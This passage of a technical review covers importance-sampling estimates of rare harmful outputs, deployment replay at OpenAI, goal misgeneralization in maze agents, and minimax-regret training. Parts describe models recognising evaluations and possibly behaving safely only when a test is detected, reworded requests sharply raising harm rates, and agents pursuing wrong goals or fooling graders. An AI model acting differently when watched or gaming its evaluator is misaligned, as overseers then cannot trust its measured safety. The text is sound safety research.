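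where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The fraction is a density ratio, used here to measure risk instead of to train against it. Suppose the model has one possible harmful answer, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the variant gives it half the time. Each harmful sample then counts as only 1/5,000. Among 500 samples, about 250 would be harmful, and the estimate would be 250/5,000 divided by 500, which is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answer in 500 attempts.

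In tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside auditors usually cannot use it on a closed model.

The estimates also show why protection may fail on inputs that nobody searched, since a tiny risk on one prompt doesn't imply a tiny risk on another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. The rewordings often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it rose to 19 percent for the worst rewording.

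A developer can still use many such estimates to forecast the worst case among new prompts. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30 percent of the reworded requests and predicted the worst case among the other 70 percent well. But they split the rewordings at random, so both parts came from the same distribution. The forecast would be less reliable if users started asking for different things.

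### Whether worst-case prompts resemble deployment

Models may also be able to tell adversarial prompts from real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more realistic test. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details and the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement answer. The accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026.

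The researchers showed transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 percent of conventional tests of scheming, cheating on tasks, coding and mathematics. Without being asked, the model also mentioned being evaluated for alignment in its written reasoning in 27 percent of scheming tests, compared with 0.02 percent of real conversations.

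None of these tests used real users' prompts selected for causing trouble, so the figures don't show how recognizable such prompts are. The copies seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and OpenAI says tests drawn from real traffic avoid the problem. Invented prompts are probably easier to recognize than difficult prompts from real users.

If harmful requests in adversarial training usually look like tests, looking like a test becomes a spurious cue, as water was for waterbirds. A model could learn to respond safely when it detects the cue but still respond harmfully to a similar request in an ordinary conversation. Reweighting the training prompts would not help if none of them combined a harmful request with a natural setting. OpenAI's experiments measured recognition and did not train on these prompts, so this risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

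Selecting difficult prompts from real users loses information about how common each failure is. OpenAI keeps a set of such prompts, called Challenging Prompts, that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases where the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. In three of the six cases where Challenging Prompts failed to predict the direction, they had produced no failures from either model.

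The two measures can move in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, answers that assisted violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in real use, while failures on the corresponding Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent. A developer who tuned a model on those prompts alone could therefore misjudge its effect on ordinary users. The higher failure rate still matters if attackers send such prompts on purpose.

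Replay's forecasts of failure rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but one was 21 times too low. Across all 20 kinds of failure in GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that failure rates would stay the same as in the previous model. OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it recommends adversarial testing for such behavior.

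Replayed conversations could also supply training examples that don't look like tests. A million replays would yield about 100 failures in natural settings if the model fails 10 times in 100,000, but probably none if it fails once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate, which applies the idea behind importance sampling to prompts. They add that even this would miss failures that arise only when a new model can do things no earlier user had thought to ask for.

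## Maze agents trained on the situations they handle worst

Failures are easier to find when a program can build new situations and score the results, as it can for an agent learning to navigate simulated mazes. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may learn the wrong thing from its rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

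Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designer intended. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training on the levels an agent handles worst can prevent this. In its main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse that runs to the corner earns almost as much in training as one that looks for the cheese. The corner is a spurious cue, like the background in a photo of a bird, but the agent learns a goal from it rather than a label.

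### Levels that tell the two goals apart

A level is one maze, with its own walls, starting point and cheese. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The agent's return in a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting slightly less. Let $V(\pi; x)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ in level $x$, and assume that returns lie between 0 and 1.

A level is ordinary if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true one. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is telling if some policy that is best for the wrong goal earns a true return more than a constant $C$ below the best possible. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are telling, because a mouse could run to the corner and stay there. If walls cut off the cheese, the level is not telling,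 because every policy earns zero true return.

The constant defines failure precisely. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that an influential earlier definition of goal misgeneralization required low reward without formally defining how low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the deployment shift as a rise in the share of telling levels, from $s$ in training to $d$ in deployment. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when $s$ is close to zero and most harmful when $d$ is close to one.

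### Why the lowest return is a poor target

Maximizing the agent's return in the level where that return is lowest is the obvious worst-case objective, but it has a problem when some levels are unsolvable, because those levels always have the lowest return, whatever the agent does. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a form of training in which an adversary designs the levels while the agent learns. They found that an adversary that minimizes return has an incentive to wall off the goal.

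Their alternative is regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets there:

$$G(\pi; x) \;=\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; x) - V(\pi; x).$$

An unsolvable level has zero regret, because no policy could have done better. Minimax expected regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the policy whose highest average regret over any distribution of levels is lowest:

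$$\min_\pi \max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[G(\pi; x)\big].$$

Here the ambiguity set contains every distribution over the levels the designer can generate. The worst distribution can put all its probability on a single level, just as it can on a single group in group DRO.

The two objectives can lead to different policies even when every level is solvable. As an invented example, suppose the best possible return is 0.2 in a hard level and 0.9 in an easy one, and training can produce one of two policies.

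| Policy | Return, hard level | Return, easy level | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Maximizing the lowest return selects A, whose return is 0.1 higher than B's in the hard level but 0.6 lower in the easy one. Minimizing the highest regret selects B.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents on the levels with the lowest returns. In the corner maze, typically about 80 percent of the levels in the adversary's collection were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. The researchers suspect that the adversary mostly found levels where the agents never earned reward and so had nothing to learn from.

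### Noise that no model can predict

Supervised learning has a similar problem with groups that are hard to predict, which is why Konti and colleagues subtracted each patient group's lowest achievable loss. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, had already proposed the same correction for a general set of distributions:

$$\min_f \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f; Z)] - \min_{f'} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f'; Z)]\Big\}.$$

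In one example, a model must predict a single number and is scored by squared error. The outcome is always 0.1 in one group, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. The model can only predict 0.3 or 0.6.

| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, noisy group | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

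Worst-case training picks 0.6, which lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 and raises the constant group's by 0.21. Most of the noisy group's loss comes from randomness that no prediction could remove. Minimax regret excludes that part of the loss and picks 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where worst-case training arguably does better. In a version of that example, one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two distributions, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. Worst-case training picks the second model because its highest loss is lower. The best achievable losses are 0 and 0.40, so the models' highest regrets are 0.50 and 0.51. Minimax regret therefore picks the first model, which is better by 0.01 on the first distribution and worse by 0.50 on the second. A distribution that some specialized model fits perfectly can thus determine which model minimax regret picks, even if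 no model that does well elsewhere can come close to fitting it.

Regret can also be easier to estimate. Agarwal and Zhang prove that if no density ratio exceeds $B$, then with $n$ training cases, the trained model's highest regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by an amount that shrinks as $B/\sqrt{n}$. For squared loss and a convex class of models, they prove that the highest regret is at most a constant times the lowest achievable value, plus a term that shrinks as $B/n$. Under the same conditions, they construct a case where the error in the worst-case loss shrinks no faster than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their paper is purely theoretical, and their algorithm must compute the best model for every distribution in the set, which is practical only for a modest number of distributions.

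### What each objective permits

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training levels. In practice, training stops at a policy that is only approximately optimal, say within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Write $V(\pi; P)$ for the average return over the training distribution and $V(\pi; T)$ for the average in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $s \le \varepsilon$, some policy satisfies

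$$V(\pi; P) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; P) - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi; T) \;<\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; T) - dC,$$

and is optimal for the wrong goal in deployment. In words, approximate maximization of average return permits the wrong goal when telling levels are rare enough.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each telling level, so its average loss in training is at most $s$. If telling levels make up 1 percent of training, its average loss there is at most 0.01. If they make up all of deployment and $C = 0.8$, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.8.

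Their second theorem concerns any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret. For every deployment distribution $T$ over the same set of levels, such a policy satisfies

$$V(\pi; T) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; T) - \varepsilon.$$

A policy with approximately minimax regret therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ in expected return by pursuing the wrong goal, however common telling levels become. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. One policy can then follow the best route in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so under every mixture of levels. The basic guarantee for worst-case training works the same way. An ambiguity set this wide would usually make that guarantee useless, but here a single policy can do well in every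 level, so protecting one level doesn't require doing worse in another.

Ordinary training can also find the right goal if it optimizes precisely enough. Being within $\varepsilon$ of the best average is a much weaker requirement than being within $\varepsilon$ in every level, but a policy that meets it still has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon/s$ in the telling levels it trains on. With $s = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, that bound is only 0.05. Ordinary training needs more precision as telling levels become rarer.

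Both the theory and the method assume that the designer can generate levels that expose a wrong goal and train the agent in them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The designer doesn't have to recognize the levels in advance or guess the wrong goal, which is an advantage over group DRO, but a simulator that can only put cheese in the corner can't produce them. If a faulty reward function also rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, running there could have little or no regret, and nothing would lead the adversary to choose the level.

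### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds on grids of 13 by 13 squares, with walls placed at random.

| World | Ordinary levels | Telling levels | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner maze | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
| Dish maze | Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys |

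In the last world, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. An agent that learns to value keys for their own sake does well when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful. In this world, the division between ordinary levels and those that reveal which goal the agent learned is only approximate.

The share of telling levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with separate tests at zero and 100 percent. The researchers then tested every agent on telling levels. They compared random sampling, which draws new levels from the training distribution, with two adversarial selectors:

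- **Prioritized level replay** keeps a collection of 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. It can select a telling level only after random sampling has produced one.
- **ACCEL** does the same but also edits the levels it has used, so it can fill the collection with variations on a useful one. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a telling one.

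Each selector used one of two regret estimators. The exact estimator calculated the best possible return with a path-finding algorithm, which is feasible only because the worlds are simple. The sampled estimator used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. Both then subtracted the current policy's average return.

In the corner maze, random sampling produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10 percent of training levels were telling. All the adversarial methods succeeded at 1 percent, and some at lower shares. In the dish maze, random sampling worked at about 1 percent, while most adversarial methods worked with fewer telling levels. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000.

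The agents that failed were still competent. They earned high returns in ordinary levels, and in levels that revealed which goal they had learned, they reached the corner or the dish instead of the cheese, or collected more keys than they could use. The adversarial methods improved behavior in these revealing levels and kept returns high in ordinary ones, but they required more computation. In the two cheese mazes, a training run took about 80 minutes with an adversarial selector and 40 with random sampling, for the same number of steps used to update the agent.

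The researchers trained random-sampling agents in the dish maze for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. At a share of 1 in 1,000, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the wrong goal, as the theory suggests. At lower shares, the longer training helped less, and the agents still did worse than most adversarially trained agents had after 200 million steps.

The dish maze results also depended on how the researchers designed the agent's view of the maze. It marked the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the agent more likely to pursue the wrong goal. When the researchers marked both once, even random sampling was somewhat robust at small shares. The extra markings made random sampling much more likely to fail but had little effect on the adversarial methods. The 10 percent and 1 percent thresholds therefore may not hold for other worlds and agents.

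### When the selector looks in the wrong place

In keys and chests, random sampling did better than ACCEL with the sampled estimator. An agent rarely earns a high return by chance in a telling level, because it has only three chests to find. If the best possible return were 3 and the agent had never earned more than 1, the estimator would treat 1 as the best possible. An agent that still earned 1 would then appear to have no regret when its true regret was 2. The adversary would therefore choose ordinary levels instead, where chests are easy to find. ACCEL's edits worsened this by filling the collection with variations on the wrong levels. ACCEL succeeded in the same world with exact regret, so the failure came from the estimate rather than the objective.

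In the main experiments, neither selector could find telling levels when the training distribution contained none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed ACCEL to move the cheese to a random square, or to switch whether keys or chests were scarce. This version filled its collection with telling levels even when the original training distribution had none, and it prevented goal misgeneralization with both estimators. Reweighting alone could not have added these levels. The result shows that an adversary can exploit variation that designers never think to sample, but the designers must first allow that variation, as they did here by letting edits move the cheese.

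The researchers also tested the trained agents with the walls and starting point fixed and the cheese moved to 122 different squares. Agents trained with more advanced methods generally handled more of these positions, but some agents still failed when the cheese was on particular squares. The theorem requires low regret in every level, and these agents had not reached it.

### Regret that training cannot remove

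The theorem is weaker when the agent cannot see everything that matters. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but require different turns. The right turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. An agent that guesses earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in each maze, and training cannot lower the worse of the two. Solving an ordinary maze earns 0.9, so regret there is never higher than 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret will keep choosing the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

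Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to such cases by adding the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the lowest achievable regret in deployment. If deployment contained only the solvable mazes, that difference would be 1. The best return in those mazes is 0.9, so the guarantee would hold even if the agent failed completely.

Beukman and colleagues repair the objective by minimizing regret in stages. They first find a minimax-regret policy, then hold its behavior fixed in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose. Next they minimize the highest regret in the remaining levels, and repeat. The agent keeps its original guarantee on worst-case regret and can still learn the ordinary mazes. In their experiments, the staged method significantly outperformed standard regret-based training when much of the regret was impossible to remove.

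Other researchers have tried to estimate regret more accurately. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent alongside the first and used the difference between their returns as the estimate. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for how badly a learned model predicts what will happen next in the level. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that their own estimator does better, especially in larger environments when combined with a new level generator. The same weakness in existing estimates caused the failure in keys and chests, although Mead and colleagues aimed to improve performance in unfamiliar levels, not to correct goals.

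*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) replaces regret with a newer objective, learnability, which favors levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This makes sense for teaching skills, but it could miss levels that expose a wrong goal. If a mouse always runs to the corner, levels with cheese elsewhere would seem too hard to be worth practicing, even though their regret would be as high as possible.

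The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given color and shape. Most agents were trained on one target and then on another. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. A simple score for each object predicted about 90 percent of held-out preferences, so the agents had fairly consistent goals even in situations not covered in training. Shape generally influenced these goals more than color did. Agents also continued to value features of their first target after training on the second, even when the second target did not share them. Adversarial training may therefore have more to undo if it starts only after an agent has learned the wrong goal, though Brown and Young did not test adversarial training.

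### Language-model agents

There appears to be no published equivalent of the cheese experiment for language-model agents. The closest method comes from Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, and works on prompts instead of mazes. The model writes several answers $y_i$ to each prompt $x$, and a reward model $r$ scores them. In one version, the estimated regret is

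$$\hat G(x) \;=\; \max_i r(x, y_i) - \operatorname{average}_i\, r(x, y_i).$$

The method picks prompts with high estimated regret more often, rewrites them to make new ones, and trains the model on the results. For Gemma-2-9B trained with DPO, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 51.6 to 60.1 percent. With a different training algorithm, the win rate rose from 52.6 to 62.4 percent.

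These scores measure how well the model follows instructions, not whether it has learned the intended goal. The estimator also has the weakness that made ACCEL's regret estimates misleading. If all the sampled answers are equally bad, the estimated regret is zero, even if a much better answer was possible. This could happen if a model consistently pursues the wrong goal on some kind of prompt.

Methods for agents that use tools or write code mostly adjust difficulty. *GenEnv* (2025) trains a simulator to produce tasks on which the agent's success rate is close to a target, and *Skill Self-Play* (2026) selects tasks at the edge of what the model can learn. Like learnability, a target success rate could exclude tasks that an agent with the wrong goal always fails. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and Persson, 2026) is closer to the maze experiments. It sets up a contest in which language models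 write environments that expose an agent's weaknesses and then write better policies in response. But the policies are Python programs, so the contest doesn't change the language models' goals.

One obstacle to a direct test is the compute it would require. According to *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), judging a candidate task normally means running the model on it, which can take a prohibitive amount of compute for agents. The paper instead trains a small probe to predict difficulty. To be useful here, such a probe would need to predict regret, which depends on the best possible result. A path-finding algorithm can calculate that result for a maze, but not for an open-ended task.

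The assumption about rewards is harder to meet. In a maze, the program that computes the reward has the cheese's location. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback on language-model agents may reward the appearance of correctness instead of success at the task. When a wrong result looks right, a grader that is easily fooled would report no regret. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a model trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training is correct. To distinguish honesty from simulation, an adversary would have to find cases where the evaluator is wrong, and the developer would need another source of the right answer.
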